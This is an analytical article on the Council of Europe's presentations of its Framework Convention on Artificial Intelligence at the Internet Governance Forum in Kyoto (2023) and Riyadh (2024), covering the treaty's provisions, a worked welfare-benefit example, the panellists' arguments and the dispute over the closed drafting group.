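# Council of Europe sessions on its AI treaty at the Internet Governance Forum, 2023–2024

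## The forum, the treaty and the sessions

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states based in Strasbourg, opened it for signature in September 2024. States from outside Europe helped to negotiate it and may join. The Council presented the treaty at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, in Kyoto in October 2023, when the text was still a draft. It did so again in Riyadh in December 2024, three months after the first signatures.

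Governments, companies, civil society groups and engineers take part in the IGF, which makes no binding decisions. In its programme for Kyoto, the Council of Europe (2023) called the forum a "global multistakeholder platform", using the field's word for this mix of participants. Nobody could amend the treaty there, but the Council could use a session to explain the text, invite objections and interest governments that had stayed away from the negotiations.

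Organisations propose sessions months ahead, and the IGF gives each one a format and a number. In an open forum, governments and international organisations present and discuss their own work. Day 0 events take place the day before the formal opening. The IGF (2024) schedule lists the Riyadh opening ceremony on Monday 16 December, so Day 0 was Sunday 15 December.

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though many people confuse the two. In Riyadh, Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who had chaired the treaty negotiations, told a questioner from the Caribbean that the Council "has got nothing to do with" the EU, according to the captions of the IGF's *Event #59 The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024). He described it as a body that European states set up after the Second World War to secure peace, with no economic side. The EU can pass laws that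 apply directly in its member states, such as its AI Act. The Council of Europe drafts treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. Its members include all EU states, as well as Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

The European Commission negotiated the Convention on the EU's behalf, and the EU can become a party in its own right. Under Article 27, EU members apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, so long as they respect the Convention's object and purpose. The Convention applies in full to their dealings with all other parties.

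### From feasibility study to open signature

Preparatory work began in 2019. According to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), an ad hoc committee known as CAHAI had to determine whether a treaty on AI was feasible. It adopted its final paper, a list of possible elements for a legal framework, in December 2021. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 to write the treaty.

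Those orders came from the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, which is made up of the member states' foreign ministers. The Committee asked for a framework convention, a treaty that sets general obligations and lets each party choose how to meet them. The text had to be based on the Council's existing standards and be "conducive to innovation", according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

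Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the talks as observers. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. Another 68 observers represented civil society and industry, but states did part of the drafting in a group that excluded these 68.

In the summer of 2023 the CAI published a consolidated working draft, and this was the public text when the Kyoto panel met that October. The committee then finished its second reading, and the Council of Europe (2023) published the resulting draft on 18 December. This draft was the basis for a third and final reading, and states could still object to any provision in it. Negotiations ended in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

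Adoption settled the wording but bound nobody. Three further steps matter for a treaty of this kind:

- **Signature** is a state's formal statement that it intends to join. It does not yet bind the state to the treaty's obligations.
- **Ratification** is the later act by which a signatory consents to be bound, usually after its parliament has approved.
- **Entry into force** is the date from which the treaty binds those that have ratified it.

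Article 30 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024, treaty series no. 225) requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before the treaty can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January, the waiting period would end on 10 April and the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

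Only Council members, the eleven observer states and the EU can sign the treaty. Any other country can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if it is invited with the consent of every existing party. A party may leave with about three months' notice. The treaty allows a single reservation, for federal states whose central government cannot impose every obligation on its regions.

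### What the treaty asks of states

The stated aim is that activities within the lifecycle of AI systems be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The lifecycle runs from design to retirement. According to the explanatory report, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights. They wanted states to carry their existing obligations over into a setting where those obligations are hard to apply, because people often cannot tell that a system has affected them, let alone how. (The report is a guide to what the drafters meant and has no authority as an interpretation of the treaty.)

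Most of the articles require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that considers its present laws sufficient may keep them. Administrative practice, official guidance and court decisions can also count as measures. Measures must be stricter where harm is more severe or more likely, but each state judges the severity and likelihood for itself. Two parties could therefore both comply while offering their citizens quite different protection, and it would be hard to show that either was in breach.

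The drafters took their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It describes a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as forecasts, text, recommendations or decisions. The drafters wanted the inference requirement to exclude simpler software that only executes rules written by people. The OECD adopted this wording on 8 November 2023, a month after the Kyoto session, so the panel there cannot have had the final definition.

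The Convention covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, while states have a choice in how they deal with the rest of the private sector. They must protect human rights and democratic processes in general (Articles 4 and 5) and put seven principles into practice (Articles 7 to 13):

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
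- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and personal data protection
- reliability
- safe innovation

These provisions vary in force. Each state must have measures "to ensure" accountability. It need only take measures "to promote" reliability, and only "as appropriate". For safe innovation, a state "is called upon to enable", again as appropriate, supervised environments for testing new systems. A lawyer would read the accountability provision as an obligation and the safe innovation provision as close to a recommendation.

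Chapter IV deals with remedies. If an AI system violates people's human rights, they must have an accessible and effective way to seek redress, and enough information to use it. Where appropriate, people should also be told that they are dealing with an AI system, not a human.

Article 16 requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to apply these measures repeatedly over an AI system's life. They include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. The Council has a voluntary method for assessing these risks, called HUDERIA.

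The treaty comes closest to a prohibition in the same article, which requires each state to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. The Convention itself does not make any use of AI unlawful. Each state decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, and it may choose a milder measure.

Enforcement is mostly left to each party, which must have at least one independent and impartial oversight body with adequate powers, expertise and resources. This can be an existing authority. The states that have joined will meet as the Conference of the Parties to review how the treaty is working, exchange information and consider amendments. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot make binding decisions, and the treaty does not provide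 for a court.

The Conference also has no fixed calendar of meetings. Under Article 23, the Council's Secretary General calls it together when needed, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or most of the parties ask. According to the explanatory report, the Conference meets only at such a request, but the treaty text would prevail.

### A claim for housing benefit

To see how the articles apply, suppose a city welfare office buys a system from a software company. The system, which the company trained on ten years of past decisions, scores each new claim for housing benefit and recommends whether to pay or refuse it. A caseworker sees the recommendation and signs the decision. The country is a party to the Convention, which is in force.

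The system meets the definition in Article 2 because it infers its recommendations from data. If the office had used a program that followed a rule written by an official to refuse every applicant above a set income, the Convention would probably not apply.

The office is a public authority, a term the drafters extended to municipal bodies. The company falls under the same rules for its contract work. The explanatory report lists the distribution of social welfare benefits among the uses of AI that states should consider.

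Before launch, national measures under Article 16 should lead the office to ask who could wrongly lose money and how badly that would hurt them. The office should also consider claimants' views where appropriate, test the system, record the risks it finds and repeat the process when the software changes significantly. If caseworkers used to refuse disabled applicants too often, a system trained on their files may well repeat the pattern. That would engage Article 10 on discrimination and Article 18 on the needs of disabled people and children. The files also contain personal data, so Article 11 applies.

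While the system is running, transparency under Article 8 might mean listing the factors behind a recommendation, an example the drafters give. Article 9 calls for someone at the office or the company to be answerable for wrongful refusals. If the office puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about claims, Article 15 would probably require a notice that it is a chatbot.

After a refusal, the claimant should be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest the decision. Effective safeguards would include human review before or after the decision. The reviewer needs competence, training and authority, so a caseworker who hurries through two hundred recommendations a day would be a weak safeguard.

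The claimant's position is also less secure here, because the duties on information and complaints apply only to systems that "significantly affect" human rights. The information must support a challenge to a decision only if the system made or "substantially informed" it. Each state decides what those phrases mean. A government could argue that the score was one item in the file and that the caseworker made up her own mind.

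The general duty to provide remedies is also limited to what a state's international obligations already require. Countries that ratify the 1966 UN covenant on economic and social rights accept a right to social security, so a country that has not ratified it may owe this claimant less, unless the refusal was discriminatory or violated another right the country recognises.

The Convention, too, places its duties on states rather than directly on the welfare office. In practice the claimant would rely on whatever national law gives effect to it and complain to a national body. If that law was weak, the matter might come up years later in the country's report to the Conference of the Parties, which could recommend a change but could not restore the benefit.

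### Which sessions took place

Both main IGF sessions on the treaty were Day 0 events, though people loosely call them open forums. The Kyoto session was Day 0 Event no. 51, "Shaping artificial intelligence technologies to ensure respect for human rights and democratic values", held from 14:00 to 15:30 on 8 October 2023. The Council of Europe held an open forum in Kyoto the next day, but it was about immersive realities such as the metaverse.

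The Riyadh session was Day 0 Event no. 59, "The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights", from 9:30 to 10:30 on 15 December 2024. The Council of Europe (2024) programme places it in Room 6, while the IGF's captions are headed Workshop Room 8. The IGF (2024) schedule listed an introduction by Bjørn Berge, the Council's Deputy Secretary General, but in the captions Schneider opens the session and Berge does not appear.

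Announcements are thus weak evidence of who spoke, and for one further session there is nothing else to go on. In the IGF's *Open Forum #19 Elaborating the world’s first international treaty on AI* (2024), a page on the forum's website, the Council set out plans for an hour's "candid discussion" of how the treaty came to be written. Schneider was to moderate. The page lists five speakers:

- Ken Kitatani of the International Council on Environmental Economics and Development
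- David Marti of the Swiss NGO Pour Demain
- Eva Pizano of Mexico's mission to the Council of Europe
- Nele Roekens of the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions
- Barry O'Brien of IBM

There is no known record that this session took place. It appears in a list of proposals that the IGF (2024) had received and was still evaluating. The session page has no transcript or report. The Council of Europe's Riyadh programme doesn't list it, though it does list a networking session on HUDERIA and open forums on online safety and the safety of journalists. Those two open forums were on 19 December, and the IGF (2024) schedule for that morning and early afternoon has no entry for no. 19 either.

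The IGF probably turned the proposal down or the Council dropped it, perhaps because the same three organisers had no. 59 on nearly the same subject, but this is a guess. Four of the five people listed for no. 19 came from outside government, whereas the panel at no. 59 consisted of officials who had negotiated for their states. If no. 19 never happened, the Riyadh meeting went without the session where the non-state observers could have given their own account of the drafting.

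The IGF warns at the top of the Riyadh caption file that passages may be missing or wrong and that the text "should not be treated as an authoritative record". The same notice appears on *WS98 Towards a global, risk-adaptive AI governance framework* (2024), another Riyadh session, so the warning is standard and doesn't indicate a particular problem with no. 59.

The transcription has some errors and gaps, however. The American speaker is quoted as praising her country's "risk mismanagement framework", though she plainly said "management". The British speaker is quoted as mentioning the first AI Safety Summit and then a "diversity declaration", almost certainly the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the summit. Bracketed question marks replace lost words, a bad connection cut off part of the Japanese contribution, and several answers to the audience are not attributed to a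 speaker.

Most of these errors are easy to correct from context, and the captions are good enough to show what each named speaker argued. The captions are less reliable for exact wording, figures or identifying who gave an unattributed answer. Digital Watch's *Event #59 The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024) also summarizes the session, but it is more useful for following the general course of the discussion than for checking particular sentences.

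## Kyoto, October 2023: a panel held during the negotiations

The Kyoto session consisted of a keynote speech, six short talks and two questions from the audience. Thomas Schneider, who was then chairing the treaty negotiations, moderated. He said at the start that he had come to help people hear from experts, not to talk about the treaty. According to the captions of the IGF's *Shaping AI to ensure Respect for Human Rights and Democracy* (2023), only one panellist, Arisa Ema, discussed the treaty at any length, and two others didn't mention it.

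The organisers reported more agreement than this in their summary on the session's page, also titled *Shaping AI to ensure Respect for Human Rights and Democracy* (IGF, 2023). They described "panelists and public" as favouring common binding rules, though neither person who spoke from the floor mentioned a treaty. The page's "key takeaways" are about climate and the environment, which came up only in passing, so the captions are a better guide to the discussion.

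### Berge's invitation

Bjørn Berge, the Council of Europe's Deputy Secretary General, gave the keynote. He said the treaty would set common principles for the design, development and use of AI systems, and that HUDERIA, the voluntary method for assessing risks, would follow. He said the negotiations were going well and that he hoped to conclude them in 2024. That was later than the committee had planned in January, when it aimed to finish by 15 November 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that month's session.

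Much of the speech was an appeal to governments. Berge named most of the non-European states in the talks and said that four of them, Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay, had joined that week. He said other "like-minded countries" still had time to join. He also said that countries around the world would be able to sign the treaty, but under the final text, states that stayed out of the talks must wait for an invitation.

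He cited the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and Convention 108 on data protection as evidence that Council treaties work outside Europe, and urged governments to join those too. He thought AI regulation should start from existing human rights law, which courts had already extended to new technology. His example was a judgment that online news portals can be liable if they don't promptly remove clearly unlawful user comments.

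### A surcharge for the wrong browser

Ivana Bartoletti, the privacy chief of the IT company Wipro, spoke next and described an area that existing law may not fully cover. She had just finished a report for the Council with the legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis. *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems* (Bartoletti and Xenidis, 2023) collected cases from across Europe and the United States. In one experiment, the group AlgorithmWatch paid Facebook to show a job advert for a truck driver without choosing an audience. Facebook's system showed it to 4,864 men and 386 women. In the Netherlands, tax authorities used a system that treated dual nationality as a sign of fraud. It flagged more than 20,000 parents who claimed childcare benefits, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

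Bartoletti complained in Kyoto that "alarmist" appeals about AI were distracting people from harms like these, which women and human rights activists had been documenting for a decade. Her argument depends on worry about future systems taking attention away from present victims. She gave no evidence that it does, and nobody on the panel argued for the alarmist view. She was more persuasive in answering the common reply that people are biased too. She agreed that they are, but said bias in software is harder to spot and to challenge. The study adds that one prejudiced bank clerk handles a few files, while a program can apply the same prejudice to thousands a day.

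Her main legal claim was that algorithms sort people into groups that don't match the ones discrimination law protects. Bartoletti and Xenidis give the example of an online shop that charges users of a certain web browser more because it has found that they look less closely at prices. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, language, religion "or other status", but does not mention browsers.

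Whether the law can help depends first on who uses the browser. If 60% of the women and 30% of the men who buy the kettle use that browser, women pay an average of €2.40 extra and men €1.20. That could count as indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group much more than others. But a woman who wanted to complain would see only her own price. She wouldn't know that her browser affected it or what anyone else had paid. The shop would have to justify its pricing only after she had made an initial case, which she might be unable to do without the shop's data.

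Now suppose that 45% of the women, 45% of the men and 45% of every other group on the list use the browser. Each group pays €1.80 extra on average, so there is no indirect discrimination on a listed ground. People with that browser still pay 10% more because a computer put them in a cluster, which is the gap Bartoletti was describing.

The words "other status" in Article 14 might fill this gap. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted a person's profession and place of residence under that heading. It is less likely to accept the use of a particular browser, since hardly anyone thinks of a browser's users as a group. Article 14 also applies only in combination with another Convention right, and it is hard to see which right the price of a kettle would engage. A later protocol contains a free-standing ban on discrimination, but only 20 of the 46 member states had ratified it when the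 study came out.

It is not obvious that the law should step in here, since shops often charge different customers different prices. Bartoletti and Xenidis say only that some of these new groups might deserve protection, for example if the pattern puts them at a systematic disadvantage. The case for protection would be much stronger if the same people were charged extra for loans, insurance and rent rather than for kettles.

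The study's claim is also narrower than Bartoletti's statement to the audience that the new categories and the legal ones "do not overlap". In the study, she and Xenidis accept that they often do. An algorithm can disadvantage an ethnic minority by using postcodes or commuting times, and the law on indirect discrimination covers this in principle, but it is difficult to prove.

Several of her recommendations addressed that difficulty. She recommended that governments consider making organisations that use AI publish statistics on its effects. She also recommended requiring checks for discrimination throughout a system's life, and obliging makers and users of AI to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Published statistics would help the woman in the first version of the kettle case but would do little in the second, where comparing women with men shows nothing wrong.

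### Trade-offs, companies and national rules

The shop would have to record its customers' sex before it could publish prices by sex, and some customers would rather not have it recorded. Liming Zhu, a research director at Australia's national science agency, discussed such conflicts, saying that data becomes less useful as privacy protection gets stronger and "You can't get both". Privacy can also conflict with fairness, because an organisation that refuses to collect sensitive data may be unable to tell whom it is treating badly. Bartoletti and Xenidis found the same problem in European law, where scholars are unsure whether data protection rules let anyone process sensitive data to look for discrimination.

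Zhu thought science could improve the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. One technique he mentioned, federated learning, trains a shared model without gathering everyone's raw data in one place. He said the public, not scientists, should decide how much privacy to give up for a given gain in usefulness.

Merve Hickok led the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that was an observer in the treaty talks. She was tired of being asked whether regulation would stifle innovation. She said regulation and innovation "must coexist" because rules create clarity and safeguards make products better. She and Zhu weren't talking about quite the same thing, but their views are hard to reconcile completely, because a company that collects less data to protect privacy usually gives up something it could have built. Schneider suggested that "perceived tradeoffs" might become "perceived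 opportunities" before the panel moved on.

Hickok also wanted the standards that govern public bodies' use of AI to bind private companies. She argued that competition alone would not protect rights and might encourage a race to the bottom. She said that industry was dominating policymaking in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, and that companies should be part of the conversation but not decide how they are regulated.

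Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, supported regulation too. She wanted it to apply to uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the same system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. She added that companies also have to govern themselves, because law moves too slowly to be the only answer. IBM had learned that an ethics team working alone would struggle to connect with the rest of the business, so it had a board with members from every business unit. The board could make decisions as well as give advice, and could stop a contract, demand more testing or add conditions for the client.

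Such a board is probably better than a purely advisory one. But Rossi gave no example of a deal the board had stopped, and its members represent the company's own business units. Hickok would presumably have asked who checks the board, but the session was running late and the speakers gave their talks one after another, so she had no chance to ask.

The negotiators were having the same argument. At a session in September 2022, some delegations had already suggested that the treaty focus mainly on public authorities, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). In June 2023 Euractiv, an EU politics news site, described an American-led push to leave private companies out, as summarised in an online forum post, *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023). Hickok did not get what she wanted on this. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell,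 2025) finds that the final treaty exempts most private-sector activity.

She also asked for bans on facial recognition for mass surveillance and on lethal autonomous weapons. The treaty could not have banned the weapons, because the Council's statute excludes national defence from its work.

Daniel Castaño, a law professor at the Universidad Externado de Colombia, said that Latin American countries don't coordinate their rules as Europeans do and that they differ widely in technology and infrastructure. He proposed a regional body to harmonise AI policy, shared infrastructure for countries that could not afford their own, and more consistent data protection law. He didn't mention the Convention, although Berge had just announced that four Latin American states had joined the talks, so it is unclear whether he thought a treaty drafted in Strasbourg would help harmonise the region's rules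 or just add another set.

Ema, of the University of Tokyo, was less concerned with making rules alike and focused on interoperability (the captions have "intra-operability"), a word then popular in the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on generative AI. She spoke as an academic, but the session page also lists her as a member of Japan's delegation to the treaty committee. She admitted that many people wondered what interoperability meant. As she described it, each country keeps its own rules but makes clear who is responsible for what and how it checks that its measures work, so that other countries can connect their systems to its own. She thought a framework convention suited this well because it lets each country choose its own measures. She and her colleagues were preparing advice for the Japanese government on what to examine before signing.

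Ema's approach works best where countries want similar results and differ over method. Schneider raised a harder case when he summed up. He said that getting governments to commit themselves to rules was "the easy part", but that countries had very different ways of making companies respect human rights, and the treaty could not simply copy one country's or one continent's. Transparency would not settle that, because two governments can explain their systems to each other while one regulates companies strictly and the other hardly at all. Schneider called the problem one of the key challenges for the negotiators and did not offer a solution.

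### Two questions from the floor

The first questioner, who introduced himself as the founder of an AI association, asked whether people might have to give up some human rights, perhaps permanently, for humanity to survive. He also asked whether those who value democracy most would accept less democratic decisions if there was no time for a full process. He addressed part of this to Rossi.

The question was about suspending rights in an emergency, but Schneider summarised it as whether people will need a right to stay human as they compete with machines. Zhu answered Schneider's version, saying that computers had beaten people at chess and Go (the captions say "golf") and that both games were more popular than ever because people find meaning in them. Rossi did not reply. Nobody answered the original question, which was the only time anyone raised the large-scale dangers that Bartoletti had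 called a distraction.

A man who worked in manufacturing and also had a university post asked the second question. He said Japanese academics worried that the big platforms were American, and asked who decides which answer an algorithm gives when Americans themselves are bitterly divided over issues such as abortion. Zhu said developers shouldn't decide. Their job was to show the trade-offs so that a democratic process could set the balance. This is reasonable within one country, but the man was asking about companies in one country shaping what people see in another, and Zhu did not say whose democratic process he meant. Ema said there was no clear answer yet. She argued that human biases are already part of these systems and that researchers need to study how people and machines interact in different cultures.

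Schneider closed by comparing AI to engines. He said that every generation believes it is living at a turning point, and that engines once did to physical labour what AI is about to do to mental labour. Societies developed hundreds of technical, legal and social norms for different uses of engines rather than one law. Traffic rules greatly reduced road deaths, but after 200 years societies still had not solved the problem of engines' carbon emissions.

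The comparison supports Rossi's view that rules should follow uses, and it implies a modest role for the Convention as one norm among many. It also gives reason to worry about timing, because many of the rules for engines came after people had seen the damage. The problem Schneider described as unsolved builds up across all uses at once, so rules written for individual uses are poorly suited to catching it.

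### The closed drafting group

Berge had told the audience that the treaty process was, like the IGF, "not limited to the involvement of governments alone". He also described civil society and the private sector as among those "leading and contributing to this work". Nine months earlier, several of the civil society groups involved had protested that states had shut them out of the drafting.

The dispute goes back to September 2022, when the committee set up a group to draft the treaty. Only "potential Parties", meaning states and the EU, could belong to it. In January 2023 Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this restriction so that countries' positions would not become public. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the article. According to Euractiv, the committee never formally took the decision, but the Council's secretariat recorded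 it in the minutes as if it had. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the secretariat had acted under American pressure because the Council wanted the United States to sign.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business group with a seat in the room, gave a similar account. According to its report to members on the January meeting, *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the United States proposed the closed group in September and Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support, but the committee did not formally approve it by consensus. The minutes then presented the proposal as approved. The ICC's earlier report on the September meeting, *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), doesn't mention a drafting group, which is odd if the committee had clearly decided to exclude the ICC from one.

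The secretariat probably did not add the decision on the drafting group months later. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) includes the decision and states that the committee adopted the list. It is dated 23 September, the last day of the meeting. But the chair may never have clearly put the proposal to the room, and delegates may have approved it as one line in a long document.

The committee took up the question again in January. Six groups, among them AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and Hickok's own organisation, had written to Schneider asking to join the drafting group or, failing that, to observe it. Four member states supported closer observation. The ICC names Slovenia and Austria as sympathetic and says the mood changed when the United Kingdom and the EU suggested keeping the decision. The other countries then agreed. The decision may have started with the United States,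 but by January European governments backed it.

Schneider, as chair, gave the committee's reasons. He said the Council's practice of involving outsiders did not mean opening every step to them. Civil society, academics and industry had already helped shape the preparatory work from 2019 to 2021. The full committee, including observers, would still meet before and after each drafting session. Within days of a session, observers would receive the new text with an explanation of the changes, and they could propose their own wording.

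Hickok was not satisfied, and later that month she published *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) on Verfassungsblog with Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes. They argued that the decision went against the committee's terms of reference and blamed it partly on the bad precedent of the Council's cybercrime treaty, which was drafted when police cooperation came first. The Council had updated its data protection treaty openly, they wrote, with civil society taking part. Berge had held up both treaties as models in Kyoto.

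The observers did keep some influence. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* confirms that they could attend the full committee, and Equinet's *Artificial Intelligence and Equality* describes how that network of equality bodies submitted comments and attended several sessions. The committee admitted Equinet and three other organisations as observers at the same January meeting. But observers could not hear states bargain. They might learn that a clause had become weaker, and even be given a reason, without knowing which government had asked for the change or whom to lobby.

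Berge's first claim was therefore true, since the process involved more than governments. His second was false, because civil society and companies contributed to the work but did not lead it. He did not mention the drafting group, and neither did Schneider, who had defended it, or Hickok, who had attacked it during the winter. Hickok did warn the Kyoto audience against making rules "behind closed doors", but she was talking about industry, which had also been excluded from the drafting group.

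## Riyadh, December 2024: the negotiators explain the treaty

By the time of the Riyadh session the text was final, and the Council of Europe wanted governments to sign it. Thomas Schneider moderated again, though he was now vice-chair of the treaty committee, as the Council of Europe (2024) noted in its announcement. According to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), six officials spoke:

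- Brendan Dowling, Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology
- Allison Peters, a deputy assistant secretary at the US State Department
- David Fairchild, a first secretary at Canada's mission to the UN
- Işıl Selen Denemeç, head of the legal department at the Turkish presidency's Digital Transformation Office
- Tetsushi Hirano of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, who joined online
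- Mauricio Gibson, who worked on international AI policy at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology

An early programme announced a keynote by Bjørn Berge, which he did not give, and listed no American or British speaker. A later programme added Peters and Gibson, whose governments had both signed the treaty in September, unlike the other governments on the panel. Maria Gabriella Mattausch of Argentina's foreign ministry could not connect, so nobody spoke for the Latin American countries that had joined the talks.

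Schneider asked each official a different, friendly question. Nobody on the panel argued against the treaty, so any awkward questions had to come from the audience.

### A floor for AI law

Fairchild said that most states had no AI legislation when the negotiations began, so there was "frankly no floor" to build on. The others returned to this argument repeatedly. The negotiators wrote a minimum that each party must now meet as it develops its own rules. Other international bodies had mostly produced principles without legal force. Canada is not a member of the Council, but it had taken part since the preparatory work because it wanted to help shape the first binding text.

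Schneider introduced Peters by remarking that the United States had been very active in the talks, as people could read "in some journals". This was probably a dig at the press reports of American pressure on the negotiations, but Peters did not respond to it. She called the treaty a "shared baseline" and thought the democracies that had agreed on it could cite it at the UN, where governments still argue about how human rights law applies to new technology. She also expected the parties to exchange good practice, as countries do under the Council's cybercrime convention.

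The argument that the treaty sets a floor is right about AI legislation but less so about rights. Hirano pointed out that the Convention aims to make AI comply with obligations that states already have. A government that used a biased system to refuse people benefits could have broken human rights law well before 2024. The treaty adds some duties specific to AI, but a country with no AI law could ratify it, point to its existing acts on data protection and discrimination, and change fairly little. Fairchild admitted that the treaty could have been stronger, though also weaker, but he did not say which parts Canada would have strengthened.

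Peters overstated the baseline's reach when she said it was "applicable to every single country" at the forum, since it binds only those that ratify the treaty. She also said American priorities on AI were bipartisan, although the government was "changing over quite soon", with Donald Trump due to take office five weeks later. She offered no evidence, but her colleague Matthew O'Shaughnessy gave some the next day at a separate session on HUDERIA. He said the White House's rules on federal agencies' use of AI built on an executive order from December 2020, during Trump's first term. This is good evidence that both parties wanted rules for the government's own AI, but it does little to show that they both wanted a treaty.

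### Acting early, in general terms

Dowling said that governments had trusted software companies in the 1990s and social media companies in the early 2000s to look after people's safety and rights, and had "learned the hard way" that this was a mistake. He wanted governments to set expectations for AI now, so that they would not look back in ten years and wish they had done more.

He also praised the treaty for not being "overly onerous or prescriptive", which fits badly with the lesson he had just drawn. He described it as setting out how governments expect "all platforms" to protect rights, but it lets each state choose how to deal with most private companies. That makes it weakest on the companies to which his argument best applies. Even if such a treaty had existed when social media began, a government could have kept trusting the companies.

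Gibson had a more practical reason for keeping the text general. Britain wanted many countries to join, including some that were only starting to regulate AI, and thought too much detail would put them off. A general text also suited Britain's approach, which relies on existing regulators in each sector. He singled out the provisions on safe innovation and on research, which he said gave scientists room to continue their work. He said Britain had acted as a bridge between delegations in the "11th hour" of the talks, when agreement looked doubtful, but did not say what had divided them.

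He also wanted clear wording, because these were legal obligations and people would not trust rules they could not understand. Clear wording is hard to combine with room for every country's approach. A phrase like "as appropriate" helps governments agree because each can read it in its own way. Schneider said finding the balance had not been easy and would be difficult again when countries applied the treaty, according to the fuller transcript in Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024).

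Schneider asked Denemeç how Türkiye planned to do that. She mostly described the country's 2021 national AI strategy, which predates the treaty by three years. The government was amending laws, working on rules for personal and non-personal data, and preparing guidelines on how to explain automated decisions. She called a binding international instrument essential, but gave no date for signing the treaty.

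Hirano said the 46 member states and the 11 other states in the talks had agreed on principles such as transparency and reliability, but now faced the difficulty of putting them into practice in ways that fitted their existing laws. He said this would take more people who understood the legal and social effects of technical properties such as accuracy. Japan had begun discussing its own framework for AI regulation that summer and was "accelerating" its preparations to sign. The sound failed as he began to describe the treaty's effect on Japan, and Schneider did not return to him.

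### Joining, disinformation and code

Nigel Cassimire, deputy secretary-general of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, asked how more countries could join and whether anyone would adjust the treaty for them. He suspected the countries that began it were like-minded. Schneider replied that any country that meets certain standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law could take part. He pointed out a Council official in the room who would talk to interested governments. He said about 70 countries had signed or joined the cybercrime convention, but more than 100 cooperated around it.

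Fairchild said he would have loved to see more observers at the talks, including blocs such as CARICOM, the Caribbean Community. He added that newcomers could still argue for changes at the Conference of the Parties. Citing the saying that a cat's colour doesn't matter as long as it catches mice, he said the treaty describes the cat and each country picks the colour.

The reply was warm, but neither man told Cassimire that Caribbean states would have to wait for the treaty to enter into force and then for an invitation. Fairchild called the Conference an annual process, though the treaty sets no such timetable. He also spoke of CARICOM itself signing up, but the EU is the only regional organisation that can. The treaty also has no agreed measure of whether a country's rules work.

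Lina Viltrakienė, Lithuania's ambassador for digital economy, asked how the treaty could help against disinformation and harmful content made with AI. Schneider said the treaty had only one very general provision on democratic processes, because those processes differ so much between countries. He meant Article 5, under which states must have measures that seek to protect them, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Denemeç added that each country could work out the details in its own law.

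Dowling said foreign states were already using AI in information operations, but that people can overstate the danger and some governments use it as an excuse to censor political speech. (The captions do not name him here, but Peters credited him with the point a minute later.) He preferred to help the public judge what they read. This is compatible with his distrust of companies, since a government that polices speech can easily become a threat itself. Peters said the treaty covers governments' own use of AI and would give democracies common ground in UN debates on disinformation.

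The treaty does little directly about the disinformation that worried Viltrakienė. One state could fine platforms and another could pay for media literacy lessons, and both could claim to meet Article 5. Nobody discussed what social media companies should do, although much of the disinformation presumably spreads through their services.

Rafael Deliz-Aguirre, a scientist and developer at the Max Delbrück Center in Germany, asked what the treaty would mean for his daily coding, the question the panel found hardest. Peters encouraged him to follow the work on HUDERIA and said the American delegation had included technical experts. Gibson said the research exemption let scientists continue some work that might affect human rights, with safeguards, but was not a blanket one. Schneider said a treaty meant to last ten or, he hoped, twenty years had to stay general. The detail would come through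 HUDERIA, which the committee was developing with the technical standards bodies that programmers know.

None of them told him plainly that the treaty binds states and so changes nothing in his code by itself. He would notice it only if his country passed a law, a public-sector customer demanded a risk assessment, or his employer decided to use HUDERIA.

### How HUDERIA works

HUDERIA grew out of a proposal that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wrote for the Council of Europe. The treaty committee adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024, 17 days before the Riyadh session. Public bodies and companies may use or adapt it, but they don't have to. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the process into four elements, followed by regular review.

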